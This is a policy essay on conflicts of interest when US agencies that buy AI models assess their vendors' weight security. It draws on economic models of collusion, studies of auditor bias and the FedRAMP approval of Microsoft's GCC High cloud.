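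An adverse finding may not endanger what the agency gains from the purchase, because an official can accept the risk and approve the system anyway. The easier this is, the less reason anyone has to soften the finding. A finding about weight security would threaten the purchase even less. In July 2025, no rule made approval of a deployment depend on how the developer protected its training cluster, so an assessor could have reported that the cluster was unprotected without legally blocking any deployment.

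A bad finding still creates problems for the agency. The official who accepts the risk has to sign for it, and an inspector general, a congressional committee or a journalist may later ask why. The vendor may also resent the finding and become less helpful. These problems are probably small when the flaw is minor, but they would be large if the agency stated in writing that a foreign intelligence service could steal the model the whole department was using.

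Assessors at some agencies, but not others, answer to people who want the product. CAISI buys little and is outside the Pentagon. The Defense Information Systems Agency is part of the Pentagon, so its cloud reviewers and their customers ultimately report to the same secretary. An assessor there may be lenient without being ordered to, simply from knowing which reports senior officials welcome and which they will want to discuss further.

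Vendors can also influence an assessor from below. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985; journal version 1986), an economics paper, studies organisations with three levels. A principal wants some work done, an agent does it, and a supervisor watches the agent because the principal can't. In one of the paper's examples, the principal is a government, the supervisor is its defence department and the agent is a defence contractor.

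Tirole explains the problem using the example of a worker who makes parts. An engineer inspects a sample and reports the number of faulty ones to the owner, who can see only that the parts have arrived. If the engineer receives only a fixed salary, the engineer gains nothing by lying, and the owner gets honest information for the price of the salary. The owner can then pay the worker less when the engineer finds more faults, which encourages careful work.

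If the worker can secretly reward the engineer, the two can share the pay the worker saves each time the engineer leaves out a fault. They both do better if the engineer reports as few faults as possible, whatever the sample showed. The owner, who can't check, learns nothing from the report and would be better off not hiring the engineer.

Vendors that secretly reward officials rarely use cash, because cash payments are easy to prove. In Tirole's examples from defence, contractors instead hire the civil servants they have dealt with, take the blame for officials' failures, or avoid arguing with decisions they think are wrong. The evidence is thin, and Tirole himself calls some of it "casual empiricism", but it includes an earlier economist's observation that the Defense Department usually sided with its contractors when reporting to Congress.

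For weight security, the public or Congress is the principal, the buyer-assessor is the supervisor, and the developer is the agent. Tirole's owner can discourage collusion by tying the supervisor's reward to a result the owner can see, such as how often the parts break. This would be hard for weights, because a theft may go unnoticed for years, or forever. Collusion also becomes easier the longer the supervisor and the agent have dealt with each other. Most frontier developers are new to defence work, so on this theory the problem should be milder now than it will be in ten years.

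An agency that assesses a vendor it buys from can have a stake in the result without any secret reward, because the purpose of the contract is to get the vendor's model. A fixed salary makes Tirole's engineer honest because it leaves the engineer with nothing to gain. An agency's assessors already have fixed salaries, but these don't remove the agency's own interest in getting the model.

A supervisor can also avoid bad news by not looking for it. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends Tirole's model to supervisors who agree beforehand to stop monitoring in return for a reward. An agency with no duty to inspect how well a developer protects its model weights can skip the inspection without any such agreement.

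Assessors have plenty of discretion in judging the security of model weights. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about the upper part of its scale, so two honest assessors could inspect the same cluster and differ by a level or more. Detailed checklists reduce this discretion, which is one reason organisations use them. Tirole expects bureaucracies to rely on impersonal rules largely because a supervisor without discretion has no favourable judgment to trade for something in return. But someone still has to decide which machines the checklist covers, and leaving out the training cluster would affect the assessment more than a generous mark on any item.

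Together, the premises imply that an agency has a motive and an opportunity to be lenient. They don't show how large the effect is, or that it outweighs professional pride and the fear of being blamed for a theft. They also don't show whether the leniency would appear in the agency's findings or only in its decisions. Experiments on auditors give some idea of how much a stake in the outcome can shift an honest person's judgment.

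### Why a buyer might want the truth

An agency that buys a model has reason to want to know about flaws in its vendor's security, because it would suffer if the vendor were careless. A foreign army with a copy of the model's weights could use it against the Pentagon, and military and intelligence agencies care more about foreign spies than most customers do. Comparing the agency to an auditor may also be misleading, because a company pays its auditor, whereas an agency pays the vendor it is judging.

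This is a good reply, but it isn't decisive, because the agency bears only part of the loss from a theft. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a model is worth 100 to an agency, that a theft of its weights would cause a total loss of 2,000 worldwide, and that the chance of theft is 20 per cent. The expected loss is then 400. If the agency bears a tenth of that loss and counts only its own share, it would calculate a net benefit of 60. An official who counted everyone's losses would calculate a net loss of 300.

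The agency in this example has no wish to deceive itself, but it has little reason to pay for a thorough inspection. Because it would bear only a tenth of the loss, it would go ahead as long as it put the chance of theft below 50 per cent. An inspection that raised its estimate from 5 per cent to 20, or from 20 to 40, would not change its decision, but would leave an awkward document in its files.

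The result depends heavily on the share of the loss the agency bears, and a tenth is only a guess. If it bore a quarter, its expected loss would equal the benefit and it would be indifferent. The NSA might well bear more than a tenth if the thief were a rival intelligence service, while a civilian office that uses a chatbot to summarise letters would bear far less. Timing also matters, because an official gets credit for a successful deployment within months but may have changed jobs by the time anyone discovers a theft.

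Most of the risk exists whether or not the agency buys, because the vendor already holds the weights, though the illustration has so far treated the purchase as the cause. If the chance of theft stays at 20 per cent either way, refusing to buy loses the agency a benefit of 100 without reducing anyone's expected loss. A purchase can add some risk by creating another copy, for example on a classified network. Each extra percentage point in the chance of theft adds 20 to the world's expected loss, so the new copy would have to add more than five points to outweigh the benefit, and a well-guarded copy probably adds less.

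Refusing to buy can make sense for the world as a whole if it gets the vendor to improve. Suppose the vendor responds by cutting the chance of theft from 20 per cent to 5. The world's expected loss falls by 300, which outweighs the 100 the agency gives up by not buying. But the agency's share of that saving is only 30, so refusing leaves it 70 worse off and it would rather buy. The vendor might also not respond. If there were only a one-in-three chance that it would, the expected saving would be 100, and refusing would just break even for the world as a whole.

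A short delay changes the agency's calculation. If the vendor would make the same improvement while the agency waited a few months, and the agency lost 25 by waiting, it would still be 5 better off by insisting. The agency's interests are closest to the public's when it can ask for better security without giving up the model, and furthest from them when it must either approve the model now or never have it. A vendor or an impatient superior may well present the choice in the second way.

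A buyer's interest in knowing how secure its vendor is helps guard against bias, but this safeguard works better for some copies of the model weights than for others. It should make the Pentagon careful about tampering, which could damage its own systems, and about the copies on its own networks. The Pentagon has less reason to worry about a theft from a commercial cloud that would mostly harm other people.

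### How far to trust a lenient assessor

Most people outside government will see at most a verdict. How much they should learn from it depends on how often the assessor passes insecure vendors. Suppose that 50 out of 100 vendors protect their weights to some agreed level, such as RAND's SL3. An outsider who knows nothing else about a vendor should put its chance of being secure at 50 per cent.

In a hypothetical group of 100 vendors, 50 are secure and 50 are insecure. An independent assessor passes 90 per cent of the secure vendors and 20 per cent of the insecure ones, so 45 of its 55 passes, or 82 per cent, are correct. A lenient assessor passes 98 per cent of the secure vendors and 70 per cent of the insecure ones, so 49 of its 84 passes, or 58 per cent, are correct.

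| Assessor | Secure vendors passed, out of 50 | Insecure vendors passed, out of 50 | Chance a vendor is secure after a pass | Chance a vendor is secure after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 45 | 10 | 82% | 11% |
| Lenient | 49 | 35 | 58% | 6% |

A pass from the lenient assessor should raise the outsider's confidence that a vendor is secure only from 50 per cent to 58. The pass is still some evidence, because this assessor fails 15 of the 50 insecure vendors, but someone who mistook it for an independent pass would be much too confident. An outsider who thought the two kinds of assessor equally likely should be about 68 per cent confident after a pass. These rates are invented and the real ones for AI vendors are unknown, so the example shows only that doubts about the assessor should lower confidence in the vendor.

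A failing assessment from a lenient agency is slightly more informative than one from an independent assessor. If officials wanted to approve a vendor and still failed it, its security is probably bad. This holds only while the agency's interests favour approval. An agency might also fail a secure vendor to put pressure on it. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic raises this possibility.

The calculation also assumes that the assessor examined how well the vendor secures its model weights. If the vendor passed an assessment of something else, such as how well its cloud service protects government data, the outsider's estimate should stay close to 50 per cent, however independent the assessor was.

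### Distorted findings and overruled findings

An agency that wants an insecure vendor's product can end up approving the vendor in two ways. In the first, the assessors understate the problem, for example by writing that the chance of theft is 5 per cent when their evidence points to 20. In the second, they write 20 per cent, and a senior official reads the report and approves the vendor anyway.

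The public sees only an agency's approval of a vendor, so it can't tell whether an official overruled a sound security finding or relied on a distorted one. An official who overrules a sound finding may have made a bad decision or may have weighed an urgent military need correctly, but the finding remains intact either way. The vendor can learn from it what to fix, another agency can make a different choice, and an investigator can later ask the official to explain. A distorted finding misleads the vendor, other agencies and investigators, as well as the official who signs the approval in good faith.

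In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole distinguish the right to make a decision from effective control over it, which depends on who has the information. The official who signs an authorization to operate has the right to decide, but if that official can't inspect a training cluster, much of the control lies with the assessors who inspected it. If they soften a finding, they have in effect accepted the risk themselves, without the authority to do so.

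Giving assessors more independence should help if they are softening their findings, but it does little about an official who reads an honest report and ignores it. The better remedy there is to require the official to explain the decision to someone outside the agency.

Disregarding assessors' findings can also distort the findings themselves. If bad findings never change a decision, assessors may stop putting much effort into them. An official who expects to approve a system anyway may ask whether the report needs the word "critical". If the assessors agree to remove it, anyone who later reads the file will see a mild finding and a decision that looks reasonable, with no sign that the assessors were overruled.

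## What studies of assessors with conflicts of interest have found

The argument for bias gives a reason to expect that an agency will lean towards approving vendors it buys from, but no estimate of how far. Researchers have measured how a stake in the outcome affects the judgments of auditors, bankers and volunteers in experiments. Those judgments were about pollution, company accounts, loans and investments, and none of the studies concerns AI or weight security.

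### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The clearest evidence comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor. Most of these factories choose and pay a private firm to do the audit. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment on 473 of them with the state's pollution regulator, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

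To check the auditors' readings, the researchers sent engineers from independent colleges to measure the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. Under the ordinary rules, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particles in chimney smoke, while the engineers found that 59 per cent did. The auditors' figures also clustered suspiciously just below the limit, with 73 per cent falling between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19 per cent of the engineers' figures. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limit.

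Some auditors probably never took the measurements, since factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit and a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Gujarat already had rules meant to keep auditors honest, but they had evidently not been enough. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report.

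The researchers put about half of the factories, chosen at random, under a different system with four parts:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random, so it could not shop for a lenient one.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' readings (back-checks).
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter only 35,000.

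False reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent. The factories also cut their pollution, mostly at the dirtiest plants, which stood to lose the most from an honest report. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more violations under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

### Which part of the reform worked

The experiment can't show how much each part of the new system contributed, because every factory in that system got all the parts. The sample was too small to test them separately.

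There is some evidence for incentive pay. Reported pollution under the new system jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the bonuses began at the start of the second year, but did not jump at the other factories. However, the researchers didn't randomise the bonuses, so something else that changed at the same time could have caused the jump. The evidence for back-checks is weaker. Auditors working under the ordinary rules became more accurate after engineers had checked one of their clients, apparently because they realised there could be more checks.

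Duflo and colleagues support random assignment and central payment mainly by reasoning about incentives. If factories can still choose their auditors, auditors known to be lenient attract business even when someone checks the readings. Without those checks, a factory can secretly pay whichever auditor it is assigned. On this view, each part needs the others, and a government that adopted only one shouldn't expect an 80 per cent improvement.

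Until a 2011 reform introduced random assignment, Italian municipalities chose their own auditors. *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) found that after the reform, towns ran larger budget surpluses and repaid more debt because they became better at raising taxes. The effect was largest where mayors had been most likely to influence their auditors. This case is closer to that of agencies assessing AI vendors because the conflict arose inside government, but the study measured towns' finances, not how often auditors wrote something false.

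Vannutelli also found larger effects where the auditors had more expertise, which suggests that more independent assessors may know less. That would be a problem for weight security, because the officials who know most about how OpenAI or Google runs its systems are likely to be those who work with the company every day.

### Bias without a payment

The Gujarat auditors had an obvious financial motive, which salaried officials lack. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested whether simply working for someone is enough to bias a professional. They gave five accounting problems to 139 auditors from a Big Four accounting firm. Half the auditors read that the company whose accounts they were judging had hired them, and would therefore want the accounts approved. The other half read that they were working for an outside investor, who would want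 to know the truth.

The researchers chose accounting that pushed the limits of the rules, in cases where the rules gave no clear answer. Auditors approved the accounting 29 per cent of the time when they imagined working for the company and 21 per cent when they imagined working for the investor.

A difference of eight percentage points is modest, but the auditors were under little pressure. The client was imaginary, and no auditor had to defend an answer to anyone. The auditors were also unusually wary, since the consent form mentioned "auditor independence and bias" and all of them had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which closed after a conviction for obstructing justice. Real clients might therefore have a larger effect. However, this was a single experiment of moderate size. It also measured the auditors' own view of the correct figures, which leaned the same way but too weakly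 to rule out chance.

In another experiment, Moore and colleagues had 112 volunteers, mostly in their twenties, negotiate the sale of an invented company. Each buyer and each seller had an agent to advise them. Afterwards the agents gave the researchers a private estimate of what the company was worth, and earned extra money if it came close to a valuation by a panel of professors, which was $14 million. The sellers' agents put the value at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million.

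Agents paid a flat fee were not clearly less biased than agents whose pay depended on the deal. The agents also underestimated their bias. They thought their roles had moved their estimates apart by about $1 million in total, but the actual gap was nearly $8 million. Seeing their clients' estimates before making their own may have influenced them, but the gap remained after the researchers allowed for this.

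In a third experiment, every agent received the same fixed fee, and the researchers varied how well agents knew their clients. Sellers' agents again gave much higher private estimates than buyers' agents. Agents who never met their clients seemed somewhat less biased, but the difference could have been due to chance.

Moore and colleagues conclude that such bias is mostly unconscious, so people can't remove it by trying to be objective, and the threat of punishment won't help much. This seems to conflict with the Gujarat results, where changing the incentives made auditors far more truthful. One explanation is that many of the Gujarat auditors knew they were inventing numbers and could stop once they no longer had an incentive to do it. An official who sincerely overrates a developer's access controls isn't lying, so a reward for honesty would change nothing. A reward for accuracy might help,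 but the one offered to the agents in the laboratory didn't correct their bias. It was only a few dollars, so a larger reward might have worked better.

### People who judge their own earlier choices

An agency that assesses a vendor it already uses is also judging its own decision to buy. Psychologists call the tendency to keep backing one's own failing choice "escalation of commitment". *Knee-deep in the big muddy* (Staw, 1976) reported the original experiment, in which participants played an executive dividing money between two parts of a company. They gave far more to the failing part if they had chosen it themselves earlier than if someone else had.

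Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997), in *Escalation at the credit window*, looked for the same behaviour in 132 Californian banks over nine years. A bank that expects a borrower not to repay should set money aside for the loss and eventually write the loan off. Managers who approved the loan have a reason to delay both steps, since each amounts to admitting a mistake. When senior managers left, banks tended to set aside more money and write off more bad loans. Recognising losses did not predict that managers would leave, which makes it less likely that they had simply lost their jobs over the bad loans.

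But successors have their own interest in declaring large losses straight away, because they can blame the previous manager and look better the following year. Sarkar, in *Effects of CEO Turnover in Banks*, studied Indian banks whose chief executives left only because they had reached retirement age, so a bank's troubles could not have caused the change. The new executives also set aside more for bad loans, and they lent less. This is good evidence that the change of executive caused the change in judgment, but weaker evidence that the old executives were hiding losses. One common way to hide losses is to lend struggling borrowers more money to keep up their payments, and this did not explain the results. The new executives may instead have been biased towards caution.

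Attempts to repeat the original experiment have had mixed results. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, tried it with 365 Polish speakers, about 50% more participants than in the original, and found no effect. Participants put more money into the more successful product regardless of who had chosen it first. However, the researchers left out a step in which people who made the first choice briefly justified it in writing. That omission may matter for agencies, which usually have to justify purchases in writing.

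Using experimental economics methods, Martens and Orzen (2021), in *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action*, found that people reacted differently to bad news when they had made the first investment and the news involved a financial loss. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), a preregistered study, reports partial support for the original finding. The effect of personal responsibility is probably real in some conditions but less dependable than its fame suggests.

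Schultze et al. (2012) found that participants who were responsible for a failing choice looked for information as even-handedly as other participants, but interpreted what they found in favour of their choice. If officials behave similarly, giving them more evidence about a vendor won't correct the bias as long as the officials who chose the vendor also interpret the evidence. The experiments tested individuals, not organisations with budgets and superiors, so they don't rule out an agency deciding not to inspect at all.

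Research on hiring is a closer parallel to choosing a supplier. Schoorman found in 1988 that managers tend to give better ratings to employees they were responsible for hiring. In *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, Dunegan, Barton and Duchon tested the remedy of having someone other than the original decision-maker review the project later. They ran the test in a working organisation and found that the remedy helped under some conditions.

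### How far the findings apply to agencies

These settings differ mainly in who has power over whom. A Gujarat factory can switch auditors, but Google can't dismiss the Pentagon as its assessor. The bank is a closer comparison because it has lent its own money to the borrower it is judging.

| Setting | Who pays whom | What the assessor could lose by being strict | How an error comes to light |
|---|---|---|---|
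| Pollution audits in Gujarat | The factory pays the auditor | Future business | Someone measures again |
| Bank loans | The bank lends to the borrower | A reputation for good lending | The borrower stops paying |
| Weight security | The agency pays the developer | A model it uses or wants to use | Someone discovers a theft, which may never happen |

The 80 per cent improvement in Gujarat therefore doesn't apply to agencies. Much of it probably came from ending a market in which factories could buy a favourable report for less than an honest one cost. The result is more relevant to the assessment firms that cloud companies hire.

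The finding that people lean towards the side they work for does apply to agencies that buy from the vendors they assess, because it doesn't depend on the assessed party paying the assessor. But buying from a company doesn't always make an assessor lenient. In the laboratory, the buyers' agents valued the company too low because their clients wanted to pay less. An agency haggling over price might likewise exaggerate a vendor's faults. The Pentagon cares more about getting an AI model than about its price, so its assessors are more likely to lean towards approval.

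Research on escalation of commitment applies better to agencies that already depend on a vendor than to agencies that only want to deploy its model. An agency that has never used Grok has no earlier choice to defend, though its assessors may still know that their superiors want it. For an agency that has already built its work around a model, the relevant finding may be about past spending rather than who made the choice. A 2012 review by Sleesman and colleagues, covering more than 160 studies, found strong evidence that people are more likely to persist when they have already spent money and time.

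The bank results suggest that an agency's judgment might become stricter after the official who chose the vendor leaves. Military officers change posts every few years, so their personal stake in a vendor often doesn't last long. But the agency still depends on the vendor after they leave. Unlike a new bank manager, who can write off an old loan and carry on lending, a new official who declares a model's developer insecure may have nothing to replace the model with.

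Paying assessors more probably wouldn't solve the problem by itself. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Di Tella and Schargrodsky of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, where higher pay reduced corruption only when officials faced a reasonable chance of an audit. That study examined whether public buyers were corrupt, not how they judged a supplier's security. None of the studies described here observed a public buyer inspecting its own supplier.

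The size of the effect on judgments of weight security is unknown, but it affects how much a pass can be trusted. In the previous section's invented example, an independent assessor passed 20 per cent of insecure vendors, and a pass meant an 82 per cent chance that the vendor was secure. If bias raised that share of insecure vendors passed by eight percentage points, as among the Big Four auditors, and changed nothing else, a pass would mean a 76 per cent chance.

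The Gujarat auditors were much worse. The engineers found about 44 per cent of all readings over the limit, and the auditors falsely reported 29 per cent of all readings as within it. If the auditors never reported a compliant reading as a violation, they cleared about 65 per cent of the violations. If an assessor passed that share of insecure vendors, an outsider who was 50 per cent confident that a vendor was secure would be only 58 per cent confident after it passed.

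Agencies could fall anywhere in this range, or outside it. To find out, the government could have two teams inspect the same developers without seeing each other's results, one from an agency that buys the models and one with no stake in them. There are so few frontier developers that this would give only a rough estimate, and the teams might disagree simply because experts disagree even without a conflict of interest. If the same team consistently gave the more favorable assessments, that would still be better evidence than anything now available.

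## Dependence on a vendor: the approval of Microsoft's GCC High cloud

In December 2024 FedRAMP approved Microsoft's Government Community Cloud High (GCC High) for some of the government's most sensitive unclassified data, although FedRAMP's reviewers had written that they could not confidently judge how secure it was. GCC High is a version of the Office 365 suite, including email and the Teams meeting software, that Microsoft runs for agencies and defence contractors. One reason the reviewers gave for approving it was that agencies were already using it.

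The written reasons for the federal approval of Microsoft's GCC High cloud include dependence on the vendor. The decision was about how well Microsoft protected government data, and the review did not cover the security of model weights.

### How dependence builds up

An agency is locked in when leaving a vendor would be impractical or too expensive. This is close to the definition Christopher Steven Marcum, a former White House policy official, gives in FedScoop's *Closed-source software makes for a bad government IT outlook* (2026). His example is the failure of Microsoft's email and Teams services on 12 November 2026. The outage lasted more than twelve hours, and customers, including the US House of Representatives, could do little except wait.

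An agency can come to depend on a product before reviewers finish checking it. FedRAMP let agencies use GCC High during its review, and the government has a similar arrangement for AI. GSA's *Buy SI*, a guide to buying what GSA now calls "super intelligence", says cloud providers must have FedRAMP authorization or be in the process of getting it. During a long review, staff move their files into the product, learn how it works and connect other software to it, so the product is harder to reject at the end than at the start.

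Other organisations may also rely on the first agency's approval, and GSA advises agencies to reuse each other's approvals when they buy AI cloud services. Reuse spreads careless approvals as easily as careful ones. A reviewer who later finds a serious problem has to consider everyone who relied on the first approval.

Low introductory prices get more agencies to adopt a product quickly. After a series of foreign cyberattacks in the early 2020s, Microsoft offered government customers a free security upgrade. The news organisation ProPublica reported in April 2026 that agencies that installed it were effectively locked into paying higher subscription fees after the free trial, because switching to a competitor would have been cumbersome and costly. Microsoft said its only goal had been to meet an urgent request from the administration to improve agencies' security.

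The GSA arranged similarly low prices for AI in 2025 through OneGov, its programme for negotiating government-wide deals with technology companies. GSA (2025) announced that an agency could buy ChatGPT Enterprise for $1. By May 2026 agencies had placed more than 120 orders for AI products under the programme, making the products available to about 3.4 million people, according to FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026).

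Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, told a webinar that these deals might not tie agencies to a product technically, but that people stay with a tool because switching is so much trouble. Tillipman also predicted that agencies would lose their bargaining power at the first renewal. The table compares the original prices with those GSA listed in late November 2026.

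| Product | Price in 2025 | Price in November 2026 | Available until |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | $1 per agency | 50% off charges for use | December 2028 |
| Claude | $1 | 40% off charges for use | January 2029 |
| Gemini | 47 cents per agency | 47 cents per agency | February 2027 |
| Grok | 42 cents per agency | 42 cents per agency | March 2027 |

The renewal terms have been more favorable to agencies than Tillipman feared. OpenAI requires no minimum spending and waived a monthly fee of $15 per user (Will, 2026, *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*). Google has extended its original price twice (Will, 2026, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*). The developers may be keeping prices low because agencies could still leave, or because they want agencies to become more dependent before raising prices.

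Agencies that used to pay $1 for ChatGPT or Claude now pay more as their staff use it more. Analysts cited in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) say such bills are hard to predict. GSA says the AI deals had saved $1.4 billion by September 2026, or about $400 for each of 3.5 million federal employees. This gives a rough idea of what the discounts were worth, if GSA measured the savings against normal prices.

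M-25-22, a White House memorandum that Marcum helped to develop, directs agencies to guard against this danger in their AI contracts, for example by securing the right to move their data and models elsewhere. Such terms make it easier to leave a vendor, though staff would still have to change how they work.

### The Justice Department's approval

GCC High came into government use through the Justice Department, according to a March 2026 ProPublica investigation. The reporters used internal FedRAMP records and interviewed seven current and former government employees and contractors. Former FedRAMP reviewers supplied much of the detail, and the Justice Department declined to answer written questions, so the account probably reflects FedRAMP's view of the dispute better than the department's.

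FedRAMP had a backlog, and many agencies had begun to review cloud products themselves using its standards. Some Justice Department officials were nervous about putting court and law enforcement records in the cloud. The department's rules allowed only US citizens to help run its computer systems unless it granted a waiver. Its specialists recommended GCC High because they thought it could meet its security needs.

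Microsoft hired an outside firm to assess GCC High, as FedRAMP required, and the Justice Department then did its own evaluation. In early 2020 Melinda Rogers, the department's deputy chief information officer, approved the product and soon deployed it across the department. FedRAMP's public marketplace then listed it as "in process". The listing was useful advertising for Microsoft, and other agencies took the Justice Department's approval as a sign that GCC High met federal standards.

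### Three years without the diagrams

FedRAMP began its own review in April 2020. It had recently started to examine agencies' reviews more closely, after GAO found that some were poor. The reviewers soon found that Microsoft had not supplied data flow diagrams, which show each step data takes between servers and where the service encrypts it. Without them, the reviewers could not tell whether data was ever unencrypted along the way.

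Microsoft said drawing these diagrams for every service would be too hard, so FedRAMP suggested starting with email. Months later the company sent a paper about its encryption strategy, but it did not show where encryption began and ended. FedRAMP supplied a template, but the reviewers said Microsoft's diagrams were never as detailed as they wanted. They also said Amazon and Google routinely provided such diagrams.

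John Bergin, Microsoft's main contact for the review, blamed FedRAMP for having no standard for the diagrams and compared its requests to a "rock fetching exercise". Microsoft says it found other ways to share the information. But two people who had worked on cloud services for federal customers told ProPublica that Microsoft's own engineers had struggled to map its products, which include decades-old code. If they are right, Microsoft may have been unable to produce the diagrams, and their absence was evidence about its security.

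In the summer of 2023, Chinese state hackers broke into GCC, the cheaper version of Microsoft's government cloud, and stole emails from the commerce secretary and other senior officials. FedRAMP had approved GCC. After a call from the White House, Brian Conrad, FedRAMP's interim director, concluded that the White House would support FedRAMP in being firm with Microsoft, and that FedRAMP would face political trouble if hackers broke into any service it had approved.

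Conrad ended the review of GCC High in October 2023 and told Microsoft it would have to start again to get approval. The reviewers had spent 480 hours on the product and held 18 detailed technical sessions, but still could not see how it protected data throughout. That is about twelve weeks of full-time work by one person, which is not much for a product with so many parts.

### From rejection to approval

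Microsoft's customers now had a problem too. A Justice official told ProPublica that Bergin had urged the department to "throw around our weight" on the company's behalf. Bergin, Conrad and Rogers, who was by then the department's chief information officer, attended a meeting with FedRAMP that December. Bergin argued that FedRAMP should essentially accept the reviews by the Justice Department and the outside assessor. Two people who were there said Rogers supported him and criticised FedRAMP's work.

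Rogers had won praise for modernising the department's technology, and would have been the official responsible if GCC High had been seriously hacked while it lacked FedRAMP's approval. Removing the product would also have been expensive and technically difficult. But the department believed, perhaps rightly, that the cloud was an improvement on its old data centres. An agency choosing between two imperfect systems can reasonably accept the better one, even if it would fail a fixed standard.

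Defence contractors had also come to rely on GCC High. The Pentagon required the cloud products they used to meet FedRAMP's standards, and Microsoft had sold GCC High to companies such as Boeing as a product that met them. Some contractors now worried that they were breaking the rules and might lose their contracts. Pentagon officials called FedRAMP to ask about the delay. ProPublica doesn't report that anyone at the Pentagon demanded approval, but FedRAMP would have understood that a refusal could disrupt defence work.

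FedRAMP's new director, Pete Waterman, reopened the review in the summer of 2024 with a different team. The team set aside the argument about diagrams and tried to examine other evidence from Microsoft. It finished reviewing only two of GCC High's many services, email and Teams, and found fundamental problems in how Microsoft looked for security flaws and how quickly it fixed them. In its summary, the team reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture".

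The same summary said that refusing authorization would affect agencies already using GCC High, and that approving the service with conditions for continued oversight was a "better value". FedRAMP granted the conditional approval on 26 December 2024. In an attached report, it listed the deficiencies, warned of unknown risks and urged agencies to review the product carefully.

Microsoft says it never received the second team's critical feedback from FedRAMP and that it has met the conditions. In *Built on Trust*, the company's public reply, Lorimer (2026) calls the reporting flawed and the technical review exhaustive. The final team examined two services, which is hard to reconcile with an exhaustive review, although Lorimer also counts the work of the Justice Department and the outside assessors. Lorimer adds that officials at each agency make the final decision to accept the risk.

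The General Services Administration did not answer ProPublica's questions about GCC High. It said that FedRAMP's job is to give agencies enough information to make their own decisions about risk, not to determine whether a service is secure enough. But the second team had written that the gaps in Microsoft's evidence would "impair the ability to make informed risk decisions", so GCC High seems to have failed even this modest test.

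FedRAMP's reviewers recorded serious doubts about GCC High and do not appear to have softened their findings. The programme approved the product anyway, so dependence affected the decision more than it affected the technical judgment. An agency could still learn about the problems by reading the attached report, but not from FedRAMP's approval alone.

### Whether using the product made Justice lenient

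The department that used GCC High accepted it, while reviewers who were not reported to use it themselves would not vouch for it. This would be expected if buying from a vendor biases an agency, but it is weak evidence of bias because the two reviews differed in several other ways.

FedRAMP asked for more detail than the Justice Department seems to have needed for its approval. FedRAMP reached its harshest conclusions in 2023 and 2024, after hackers exploited Microsoft products in two major attacks. The department had made its decision before either attack was public. FedRAMP also had its own reason to be strict, since it expected blame if an approved service failed and would not have had to replace GCC High if it rejected it. Microsoft says that Rogers stands by the 2020 evaluation and thinks FedRAMP improperly dismissed the department's work.

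The Justice Department had not yet deployed GCC High when it approved the product in early 2020, so it could not have depended on it then. Any bias would have come from wanting to deploy it. By December 2023 the department did depend on GCC High, and Rogers was also defending an earlier personal decision. The main evidence for bias from dependence is Rogers's support for Microsoft at that later stage. Eric Mill, then a senior GSA official for cloud strategy, told ProPublica that FedRAMP's staff thought Rogers was unwilling to press Microsoft.

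Agencies can also miss problems because they check too little. GAO's *Selected Agencies Need to Better Protect Cloud Data* (2026) examined two cloud systems at each of four agencies and found that the agencies fully carried out continuous monitoring for only three of the eight. Most had plans for it, but they did not always review the security material providers sent. The Justice Department was not included, and GAO warns that these four do not represent all agencies. Still, a poor review could easily have come from a shortage of staff or attention rather than a wish to protect a vendor.

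The Justice Department's review left at least one important gap. A department employee told ProPublica that officials learned only from its 2025 reporting that engineers in China had helped maintain GCC High, despite the department's rule about US citizens. Microsoft acknowledges that the written security plan it gave the department did not mention foreign engineers, but says it told Justice officials about them before 2020.

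FedRAMP may have missed the same thing. In 2025 ProPublica reported that engineers in China had also worked on the cheaper GCC, supervised by US-based "digital escorts". Microsoft said it had described the escort arrangement in its FedRAMP documents but would not say whether those documents mentioned China. So an assessor that is independent of the buyer can still overlook a serious risk, especially if it works mainly from documents the vendor writes.

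An agency that depends on a vendor can sometimes still object to its practices. *Pentagon Warns Microsoft* (Dudley, 2025) reports that the Defense Department sent Microsoft a formal letter of concern and opened an investigation after ProPublica revealed that engineers in China had also maintained the Pentagon's cloud systems. Microsoft stopped the practice. The department could protest without giving up the product because Microsoft could change who maintained it. FedRAMP had a harder choice over GCC High because the flaws were in the product or hidden in parts that nobody had examined.

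### A shortage of staff

FedRAMP's small team could not keep up with companies' applications and would have struggled even if no agency had depended on GCC High. According to ProPublica's April article, FedRAMP approved GCC High partly because it lacked the resources to continue the review.

FedRAMP's shortage of resources helps explain why the review took so long and why the second team examined only two services, but not why an incomplete review ended in approval. FedRAMP was also short of resources in October 2023, when it turned Microsoft away. By December 2024 it had a new director, whose preferences may have mattered, but the written summary listed the existing use of GCC High as a reason to approve it.

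The staff shortage also increased dependence, because more agencies adopted the product while they waited for a decision. A larger team might have rejected GCC High in 2020, when few organisations would have had to replace it. More staff in 2024 would have identified more flaws, but agencies would still have been using the product.

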